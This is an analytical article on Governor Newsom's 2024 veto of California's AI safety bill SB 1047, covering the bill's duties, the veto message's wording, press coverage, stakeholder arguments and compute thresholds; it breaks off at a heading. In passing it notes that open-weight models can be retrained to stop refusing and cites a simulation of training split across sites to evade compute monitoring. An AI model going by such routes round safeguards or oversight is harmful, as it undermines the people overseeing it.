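# Newsom's SB 1047 veto and the line about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement"

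## What the veto message said and how it was reported

On 29 September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He returned the bill to the legislature with a signed letter explaining his reasons, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), in which he wrote of "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". Reporters and commentators widely quoted this phrase as the reason for the veto. The phrase ends a longer sentence about small AI models, and most of the message is about whether a law should single out AI models by their size.

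Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (Axios, 2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, also wanted Newsom to sign it.

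### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill applied only to "covered models." The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined these as models whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

A second rule dealt with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on more data, so a specialized version of a very large model could still fall under the bill. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Unmodified copies and lighter modifications generally counted as "covered model derivatives", and the original developer had to plan for the risks they posed.

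California's Government Operations Agency was to reset the compute figures by January 2027, and every year after that, to track the models posing a significant risk. The dollar figures were set in the statute and adjusted only for inflation. This matters for the governor's main complaint because the agency could have lowered the compute threshold a long way if the evidence supported it, but a model that cost $20 million to train from scratch would have stayed outside the law however dangerous it was.

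SB 1047 defined "critical harm" as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of loss from a model acting with little human oversight, if its conduct would be a serious crime for a person; or other harms of comparable gravity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

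Most of the duties applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the press called a kill switch. The shutdown covered the training run and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies held by other people, such as those made after a model's public release. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. It had to make senior staff responsible for following the protocol and publish a redacted version.

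SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance each year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement to the state's attorney general. The developer would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These incidents included theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a critical failure of its controls, and autonomous behavior that no user had asked for, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

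The bill let the attorney general sue over violations and seek damages or a court order. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and called for plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to widen access to computing power.

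The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint five members, subject to state senate confirmation: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure security. Legislative leaders would choose the other four. Newsom described the board as a state entity "to oversee the development of these models", but the bill gave it narrower powers than that suggests. It would approve the agency's thresholds, audit rules and guidance before they took effect, and developers would not need its permission to train or release anything.

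The state senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1. Reports of the 28 August vote in the Assembly, the lower house, disagree. The count was 41 to 9 in the Los Angeles Times article *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), 45 to 15 in Campus Technology's *California Passes AI Safety Legislation, Awaits Governor's Signature* (2024), and 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (2024), from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Votes added after the roll call explain most of the difference. Assembly members can add their votes if no colleague objects, and the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) lists fourteen who did so on SB 1047, seven for and seven against. Adding these to 41–9 gives 48–16. The count from Wiener's office has the same total of 64 votes but puts one member on the other side, and 45–15 was probably a count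 from partway through the day. The senate approved the amended bill on 29 August, and it went to the governor.

### The message from beginning to end

Newsom began with a short summary of the bill. He then wrote that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that he took the responsibility to regulate them seriously. He also mentioned other AI bills that legislators had sent him that year to address what he called current risks, such as deepfakes, online privacy, threats to infrastructure, and disruption at work.

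On the second page, where his main argument begins, Newsom framed the debate as whether regulation should depend on "the cost and number of computations needed to develop an AI model" or on a system's actual risks, whatever its size. He opposed regulating by size, first because a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". People who know that a safety law exists may assume it protects them, even if the danger comes from a model below its threshold.

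Newsom wrote that smaller models "may emerge" as equally dangerous, but he named no such model and cited no study. His reasoning also has a gap. If small models are as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is a wider law that covers both, and he could have asked for one when he vetoed SB 1047. The clause about innovation, which comes next, is the only part of his paragraph that counts against regulating more models.

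Newsom's second reason was that SB 1047 took no account of whether an AI system operates in high-risk environments, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" as long as a large system performed them. This is an argument for use-based regulation, in which the rules depend on what a system does, regardless of the size of its model. Newsom faulted the bill first for covering too little and then for covering too much, but the two complaints are consistent because both rest on the view that size is a poor measure of risk.

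The second complaint is accurate in that the bill's duties attached to the model, so a company whose covered model only summarized emails would still have needed a protocol, an audit and a shutdown capability. But the required tests and safeguards were aimed at critical harms, not at summarizing emails, and a general-purpose model may be able to contribute to those harms whatever its developer sells it for.

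After this the message turns conciliatory. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he called for safety protocols, guardrails set in advance, and clear, enforceable consequences. But he objected that SB 1047 was not based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which seems to mean evidence about where the technology is heading.

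Newsom also rejected two arguments that would have made the veto easier to justify: that there was no problem to solve, and that California should stay out of matters that touch national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress does nothing, but that it must be based on evidence and science. He cited two examples of the right kind of work: the guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was preparing, and the risk analyses begun under his own 2023 executive order. He did not mention that SB 1047 required developers to consider the institute's guidance and required the state's audit rules to be consistent with it.

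In the last paragraph of the veto message, Newsom promised to work with legislators, federal partners and academics on "the appropriate path forward, including legislation and regulation". A later California State Assembly committee analysis recorded that the governor had acknowledged the risks when he vetoed the bill.

### The sentence itself

In the much-quoted sentence, Newsom wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models SB 1047 targeted. After a dash, the sentence continues "at the potential expense of curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

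Read strictly, the sentence does not work, because nothing in it refers to a law that might curtail innovation. Its subject is the smaller models, its main verb is "may emerge", and it mentions SB 1047 only to identify the other models, which the bill targets. To find what would curtail innovation, a reader has to go back to the previous sentence, whose subject is the bill and its regulatory framework.

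The phrase "at the expense of" causes more trouble, because it normally introduces the thing someone gives up. A builder who finishes early at the expense of quality has sacrificed quality. Read literally, "at the expense of curtailing" innovation means giving up the curtailing and leaving innovation unhindered, which is the reverse of what Newsom meant. He presumably wanted either "at the potential cost of curtailing the very innovation" or "at the potential expense of the very innovation", and the published wording looks like a blend of the two. The letter also gets the name of the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrong.

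The phrase "in favor of the public good" can modify either "advancement" or "curtailing". If it modifies "advancement", Newsom was describing innovation that drives progress for the public's benefit, and worrying that the bill would restrict it. If it modifies "curtailing", he was describing a trade in which the state restrains innovation for the sake of the public, which a supporter of SB 1047 might have gladly accepted.

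The closing paragraph settles how to read the earlier sentence. Newsom wrote there that the state had to protect people from real dangers without "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology to advance the public good". Here the technology advances the public good, so the earlier phrase about the public good belongs with "advancement". Badly chosen protection might thwart that promise, so the bill must also be what would curtail innovation. Together, the two central sentences of the message mean that a law covering only the biggest models could leave people feeling safer than they are, because smaller models may prove just as dangerous, and that it might also hold back innovation that benefits the public.

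Newsom made that last point modestly, qualifying it with "potential" and using the word "innovation" nowhere else in the message. He did not estimate the cost of compliance or identify any kind of research that the bill would stop. He came closest to explaining how the bill would curtail innovation when he complained that it applied stringent standards to basic functions.

### How news outlets reported it

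Reporters reduced the three-page message to a few lines, and they cut different parts. Engadget, in *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and GZERO Media, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, both printed the "false sense of security" sentence and the one after it in full. The newsletter thezvi did too, and told readers to read the passage again. The Hill quoted the second sentence in full except for the word "as". Readers of these accounts could see that the remark about innovation depended on a point about small models.

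CALÓ News carried a report by CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers state politics, which left out the first half of the sentence and said Newsom criticized the bill for "potentially" curtailing innovation. The cut fixes the grammar by making clear that the bill does the curtailing, as Newsom meant. But it also presents an afterthought as his criticism and leaves out the smaller models.

Other outlets highlighted different reasons. The Los Angeles Times, in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), attributed the veto to concerns that the bill focused on large models and could create a false sense of security. Axios emphasized the complaint about deployment. Both accounts reflect the balance of the message better than the innovation clause alone does.

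Fortune (2024) also discussed deployment but overstated Newsom's position, reporting that he had called for a future bill limited to AI in high-risk settings. In the message, Newsom faulted SB 1047 for ignoring such settings but did not commit to a bill covering only those settings. Fortune also described the 50 "leading" AI companies as the 50 largest.

The loosest paraphrase came from an NPR story, published by Michigan Public as *California Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill that divided Silicon Valley* (2024). According to the story, Newsom noted that the bill's "stringent" requirements could burden the state's leading AI companies while Silicon Valley competes in a global race. The word "stringent" is Newsom's, but the burden on companies and the global race are not in his message. He objected to the stringent standards because they would apply to harmless functions. Since he was worried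 about curtailing innovation, he was probably also worried about burdening the companies that do the innovating.

The same story paraphrased Newsom as warning that "smaller upstarts could prove to be just as disruptive". He had written about smaller models, which can come from very large companies, and had called them dangerous. In Silicon Valley, "disruptive" is close to a compliment. Together, the two changes make a point about safety read like one about competition between startups and large companies. The story later quotes the original sentence in full, so a careful reader could have caught the difference.

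Newsom's veto message does not include the warning, made during the fight over SB 1047, that AI companies or their staff would leave California. Michigan Public correctly attributed that warning to a letter that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to Wiener the month before the veto. Kwon wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs "to leave the state in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Fortune likewise reported the fear of driving innovation out of California as part of the months of debate among technology companies. In the message, Newsom cited the number of AI companies in the state as a reason to take regulation seriously.

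## How the governor, industry and safety advocates explained the veto

Twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed SB 1047 on stage with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, at the software company's annual Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. *California Governor’s desk overflows with AI bills* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that Newsom said he wanted rules that supported "risk-taking, but not recklessness". He said SB 1047 made this difficult because of the "outsized impact" it could have and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

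*California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, a San Francisco Chronicle article reprinted in Government Technology, broadens Newsom's remark about a "chilling" effect by applying it, in the reporter's own words, to the AI industry. Where the article quotes Newsom directly, he is talking about the open source community, meaning developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download and change. SB 1047 did not apply to small models, but many startups build their products on large ones that Meta gives away. If the bill had led Meta to stop, those startups would have been harmed even though the law did not apply to them.

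Newsom also said of California's lead in AI, "We dominate this space, and I don’t want to lose that," according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). He was weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he called some of the other bills on his desk "more surgical". He seems not to have decided by then. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he said the decision on SB 1047 "depends on who the last person on the call was".

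### How the governor's two claims fit together

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered too few models and that it would curtail innovation. Together, these objections make sense as a claim that the bill would have improved safety too little to justify its limits on innovation, even though a broader law would presumably limit innovation more.

Someone can reject a safety law both for doing too little and for hindering research too much. Suppose the law slows down some useful research and also misses part of the danger. Each dangerous model it doesn't cover reduces its benefit without reducing the harm to research. If the public then overestimates how much protection it has, legislators will also feel less pressure to deal with the remaining danger.

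Newsom could consistently reject both SB 1047 and a version extended to small models, and ask instead for a law with a different test for which models it covers. Extending the bill's duties to small models would have closed the gap in coverage, but it would also have imposed audits and safety protocols on startups and universities, which can least afford them. His argument holds only if small models are about as dangerous as large ones, the bill's duties are a real burden, and a partial law would give the public a false sense of security. Newsom offered no evidence for any of these claims in his veto message.

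Zoe Lofgren, a California representative and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had made a similar case in a 7 August letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She feared the bill would harm the state's innovation economy "without any clear benefit for the public". But she doubted the benefit for a different reason, arguing that the tests and standards the bill relied on did not exist yet and that it neglected harms people were already suffering, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Lofgren wanted AI rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The veto message uses the same words about federal work, so Newsom or his staff had probably read her letter.

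### Industry and its allies in Congress

Business groups explained the veto almost entirely as a way to protect innovation. Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, thanked Newsom in a statement and said that SB 1047 "would have stifled AI innovation" and put the state's position as a global hub at "tremendous risk". She didn't explain there how the bill would have done this, beyond saying that it "missed the mark in key ways".

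In OpenAI's letter of 21 August, Jason Kwon warned that engineers would leave the state and wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models (OpenAI 2024). The harms the bill addressed included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and federal agencies have expertise in those areas. Kwon argued that every agency would end up weaker if states competed for the few people who understand both weapons and AI, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow companies down.

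Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but rejected the company's main argument by writing that California did have a role in regulating national security risks. In a statement printed by Axios after the veto, OpenAI said it looked forward to working with the state on "deepfakes, child safety, and AI literacy", but did not list frontier models.

Google also thanked the governor. Meta had told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The company also held events to rally startups against the bill. The startup funder Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it too. San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organizations that registered opposition.

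Eight California Democrats in the House took the unusual step, for members of Congress, of writing to Newsom against a state bill. According to Roll Call, they wrote that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do". In August, Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reports. After the veto, she thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than big tech, to dominate. Her praise is hard to reconcile with his veto message, in which he complained that the bill left small models alone.

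The industry was divided over the bill. On the same day that OpenAI wrote to Wiener, Anthropic (2024), one of the companies SB 1047 was meant to regulate, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it added that it was not certain of this. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reports that Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, called his own endorsement a "tough call". After the veto, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described the core of the bill, published safety policies and some way of checking that companies follow them, as "a prerequisite for building a large and thriving AI industry".

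### The bill's supporters

Wiener replied to the veto message in a release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He summarized Newsom's criticisms as "that the bill doesn’t go far enough, yet goes too far". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", because leading AI researchers had helped to write it. He said the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, only their own promises.

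Two of the bill's sponsors explained the veto differently. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund treated it as a misjudgment of the danger, calling it an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public’s safety" because threats from AI may materialize quickly. Teri Olle, director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry".

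Olle also disputed that the bill was bad for innovation. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), she described the veto as a missed chance to drive innovation by widening access to the technology, a reference to CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster. Even Lofgren supported that part of the bill. Olle claimed that 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill. A later poll, which a critic of the bill helped to word, found 62 percent in favor and 25 percent against.

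The governor, industry and safety advocates disagreed about whether a model's size is a good indicator of how dangerous it is, whether rules like SB 1047's prevent much innovation, and whether Newsom had given his real reason for the veto.

### Size, use and danger

Timothy Lee, a technology journalist, made the best case for Newsom's view of model size in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He imagined a legislator in 1984 who worries about remote-controlled bombs and hidden cameras and requires chip makers to certify that their chips are safe. This wouldn't work, because the same image sensor can go into a smartphone or a spy camera. Lee thinks AI models are similar, because nobody can judge a model's risk until it is built into a product, and the model's maker can't foresee every product.

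Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported SB 1047 and writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks this misjudges the danger. He argues that people can quickly put a sufficiently capable general model to almost any use. If its developer has published the weights, nobody can take it back, and a rule against harmful uses won't stop a terrorist or a hostile government. In his view, only the developer can take precautions early enough. A commenter on Lee's article made the related argument that if AI might become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, governments should control the components, as they do with fissile material. The chip analogy works only if the worst harm a model can do is fairly limited, which the two sides dispute.

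Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, opposed SB 1047. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that Newsom was wise to veto a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew". He also took Newsom at his word about wanting to regulate AI more in future, and worried that use-based regulation could mean government rules for every industry that uses AI, written before businesses have worked out what AI is good for.

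Ball's example was a policy under Newsom's own 2023 executive order that required businesses bidding for state contracts to document their uses of generative AI. He compared this to asking firms to list all the ways they use computers, which some would avoid by doing the work on paper. He also doubted that the list of "high-stakes" uses would stay short, since officials already count casinos and ballparks as critical infrastructure.

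Mowshowitz agreed with him about the burden. Rules on use would apply to anyone who deploys AI, including the small companies and universities that SB 1047 left alone. Lee conceded that such rules could be stricter and more burdensome than SB 1047, but he still preferred them because regulators could ask more precise questions. If these three are right, Newsom's alternative might have curtailed more innovation than SB 1047.

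How bad it would be depends on how lawmakers write the rules. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) argued about this with Ball in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, a podcast from the legal site Lawfare. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, said that the only plausible way to regulate AI was sector by sector. Lawyers, for example, already have a duty to check that the cases they cite exist, even when a chatbot drafts the brief. Ball did not object. He favored what he called "conduct-based" regulation, which would start from existing law and add to it only after someone had demonstrated a gap, as with malicious deepfakes. But Newsom asked in his veto message for guardrails before harm occurs, and it is hard to see how Ball's approach could provide them for a catastrophe.

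### What the bill would have cost

Lee thought the large companies selling access to their own models could have complied easily, since they already took many of the precautions SB 1047 required, but that the bill would have been a serious problem for open models. A company like Meta can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can train the model to stop refusing. SB 1047 would have made the original developer partly responsible for these modified versions, and Meta's lawyers might well have advised against releasing large models at all.

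Rozenshtein went further on the podcast and suggested that the bill effectively banned advanced open models. Ball replied that the final shutdown requirement spared open models, but he still could not see how open models that were much more capable would be compatible with the law. This concern about open models is the strongest version of the innovation argument, and it matches what Newsom said at Dreamforce. Many supporters of the bill would accept losing such models, because an open model with dangerous abilities is the hardest kind to recall.

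Mowshowitz tried to measure the bill's overall cost using share prices. On 17 September, the day of the Dreamforce remark, traders on the betting site Polymarket cut the chance of SB 1047 becoming law from 46 to 20 percent. If investors had expected the bill to hurt AI, shares in companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia should have risen. Mowshowitz saw no substantial movement that day or on the Monday after the veto.

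This is decent evidence against the more dramatic warnings. A law that seriously threatened American AI would also have threatened Nvidia's sales, and investors had good reason to notice. But the test can't detect harm to university labs or to startups without publicly traded shares, the groups Newsom said he was worried about.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Mowshowitz thought the real reason Newsom vetoed SB 1047 was some mixture of concern for the industry, successful lobbying and presidential ambitions, not that the bill covered too few models. "A more comprehensive bill would have been more likely to be vetoed," he wrote. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI, wrote that Newsom was in the pocket of lobbyists and that "if there were a more comprehensive bill he'd veto that one too". Michael Cohen, another supporter of the bill, pointed out that Newsom could have contacted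 Wiener's office at any time to say "your bill doesn't go far enough", or could have signed the bill and widened it later.

Piper and Mowshowitz are very probably right that a lower threshold would not have won Newsom over. A year later he signed SB 53, which his office describes in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) as putting guardrails on frontier models, so he can't have objected absolutely to narrow coverage. Their point refutes the simple claim that Newsom wanted the same bill covering more models. It doesn't refute the argument that SB 1047 was a bad trade, because a governor who believed that would also have vetoed a wider version. Mowshowitz partly recognized the distinction. He thought Newsom's preference for regulating uses was merely wrong, and he reserved his scorn for the "false sense of security" argument.

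Cohen's point about silence is harder to answer. Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office did not engage with his while the bill went through the legislature, although Wiener had met many of the bill's opponents and amended it in response. Newsom does sometimes negotiate over bills he dislikes. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he released a veto of a bill on driverless trucks and said its backers had turned down several amendments he had offered. He could have offered amendments to SB 1047 as well if he thought its coverage was a fixable flaw. He may have thought that changing which models the bill covered would require a different bill, but he could have told Wiener so.

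Mowshowitz also accused Newsom of reversing himself, first worrying about the "little guy" and then complaining that the bill exempted the little guy. This charge is less convincing, because at Dreamforce Newsom was worried about open source developers, and a law that applies only to large companies can still hurt a startup that uses one of their models. Oddly, the veto message never mentions open source, although harm to open source developers was the one concrete harm he had described in public.

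The objection to narrow coverage predated the veto. Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, had raised a version of it on 19 August in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, which they copied to Newsom (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They argued that if only a few large firms had to comply, those firms could bend the rules in their own favor, and they wanted small firms to have a way of meeting the same requirements. They were worried about corporate power and did not claim that small models were dangerous.

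Most of the veto message matches what Newsom had said at Dreamforce, where he talked about innovation, demonstrable and hypothetical risks, and his preference for "surgical" bills. Press accounts of that talk don't mention the message's argument about a false sense of security. It looks like Newsom or his staff added that argument to a decision he had reached mainly on other grounds. If so, people who quote the innovation clause as the reason for the veto may be closer to his motive than the order of the message's arguments suggests. Mowshowitz's first suspicion was that Newsom feared for the industry, which Newsom more or less said himself.

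There was plenty of lobbying, but the evidence that it explains the veto is weaker. Facebook and Google spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters, according to the Los Angeles Times. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against his recall, and Benioff is godfather to his oldest child. Lorena Gonzalez, head of the California Labor Federation, said that the governor's "favorite word is 'innovation.'" But given his history, Newsom might have worried about innovation without being lobbied. He also signed a law that year restricting addictive feeds for children, over the opposition of a trade group whose members include Meta and Google.

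Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that a veto may simply have seemed the safer choice, because few people in Sacramento could predict how SB 1047 would affect the industry and many companies were calling it dangerous.

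## Whether a size threshold misses dangerous models

Newsom's warning about a "false sense of security" assumes that smaller models may be as dangerous as the large ones SB 1047 covered. It also assumes that the public would relax once California had a safety law, even if the law didn't address much of the danger. The warning depends on both assumptions, because people would be right to feel safer if the law covered every dangerous model, and a partial law wouldn't mislead people who stayed worried.

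### Three invented models

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at around $100 million. The bill's operations and dollar thresholds therefore covered roughly the same models.

Two hypothetical companies illustrate Newsom's complaint. The first spends $200 million training a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and uses it only to answer customers' questions about late parcels. SB 1047 covers the model, so the company takes on all of the bill's duties. The second spends about $100,000 training a small model on biological data with 10^23 operations. Even if this model turns out to be as good at designing toxins as medicines, SB 1047 doesn't apply, because neither of the bill's tests, training compute and cost, measures what a model can do.

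The third company takes a model trained with 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 9.5 × 10^25. The total comes to 1.05 × 10^26 operations and about $105 million, and the bill would have applied if the company had done all this in one training run. But SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only when the starting model was already a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that "it appears" such a model would not have been covered. They are probably right, but because the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a covered model, a court could have treated the second stage as ordinary training and added the two figures together.

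This gap would have been easy to close. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute, including fine-tuning, exceeds 10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos think that counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, since it usually uses less than 1 percent of the original training compute and people had already published more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute.

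That figure comes from a scaling law, a formula relating a model's compute to its error. Error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so it must fall by about 2 percent before the improvement can confidently be called real. In the formula, error is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15, so a 2 percent improvement takes 14.4 percent more compute. The third company's fine-tuning used 950 percent of the original compute. Only a rich company could use this loophole, and a better-drafted bill would have closed it. The biology model is much harder to cover, because a training threshold low enough to include it would also include thousands of harmless models.

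### What a size threshold does well

SB 1047's first duties applied before training began, when there is no model to test but a developer knows roughly how much computing power it plans to use. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in comparing possible thresholds, noting that a model can be tested only after it is built and that its effects on the public appear only after release. Newsom requested the report in the month of the veto, and Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the group that produced it.

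A size threshold also spares small firms. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that cost and compute thresholds let regulators concentrate on the most advanced developers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute "a useful proxy" for what models can do, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks.

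A fixed threshold also covers more models as companies spend more. No known model had crossed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so SB 1047 would have covered no publicly known model at the time of the veto. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first to cross that threshold in February 2025. Epoch projected that about 30 models would have crossed it by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80.

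Watching the largest models could still be useful even if smaller ones later become just as dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by six months to a year. If the leading developers usually reach a dangerous ability first, making them test for it gives everyone else some warning. This wouldn't help with a specialized model with an ability the general models lack.

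Regulators can in principle check a developer's figures against records from the data centers it used, but a determined developer could make that check difficult. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) simulates training spread across many sites, each too small to be detected under a proposed monitoring regime. In the simulation, 101 such sites matched the computing power used for GPT-4.

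### Powerful models below the threshold

The best evidence for Newsom's first claim comes from general models, including some made by the largest developers. This table's figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama come from their developers, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* takes the other two from Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Training operations | Share of SB 1047's threshold |
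|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66% |

If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, SB 1047 would not have covered OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025. It would probably also have missed o3, an earlier OpenAI model that outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists in a test reported by Bommasani and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts o3 at less than three times GPT-4's training compute, which is well short of 10^26.

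The reason is that developers began to change how they trained models at about the time of the veto. They used to put about a hundred times more compute into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, than into the later stages. Then they found ways to train models to reason through a problem in steps. Epoch AI estimates that this cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold, so that $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training could match what had taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. Epoch expected the savings to run out and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5, so the threshold may have been worst placed in 2025.

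Reasoning models also use more computing power each time they answer. Bommasani and colleagues consider this one of the main changes since the veto. They cite OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which they say also showed that a given level of performance had become cheaper to build. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on answers can often replace about 99 percent of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one trained with 10^26, although every answer would need the extra compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the American, European and British threshold schemes covered this compute. He still considers training thresholds a useful first screen, "necessary" but "not sufficient".

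The reported cost of a cheap model can also be too low. According to Casper and colleagues, the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training R1, whose outputs DeepSeek used to improve V3. A law that relied on such figures would miss models because their costs were undercounted, a problem that better accounting rules could fix.

DeepSeek is nonetheless strong evidence for Newsom. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested several models on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting needed for biological work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model and that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 did about as well. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, which had used a thirtieth of the bill's compute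 threshold. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but SB 1047 would have required developers to run tests of this kind, and here a model's size was a poor guide to its score.

The evidence on much smaller models is about lesser harms. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, collected results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach one benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated that ten older data-center chips, which together cost thousands of dollars second-hand, would be enough to run any of the disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and deepfake campaigns he studied. Some of the tools are both small and specialized, as Newsom said they might be. In one study, people could spot the output of a small image generator only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

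Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small can carry out the campaigns successfully. Even if they can, fraud and fake images mostly fall far short of the critical harms SB 1047 targeted. His work therefore shows that small models can be dangerous, but not that they are "equally or even more dangerous" than the largest ones.

It does show that lowering the threshold would be a bad remedy. Puri also measured ordinary work, such as transcribing calls and predicting protein structures, and every task needed more computing power than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop all of this ordinary work.

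### Whether the threshold could have adapted

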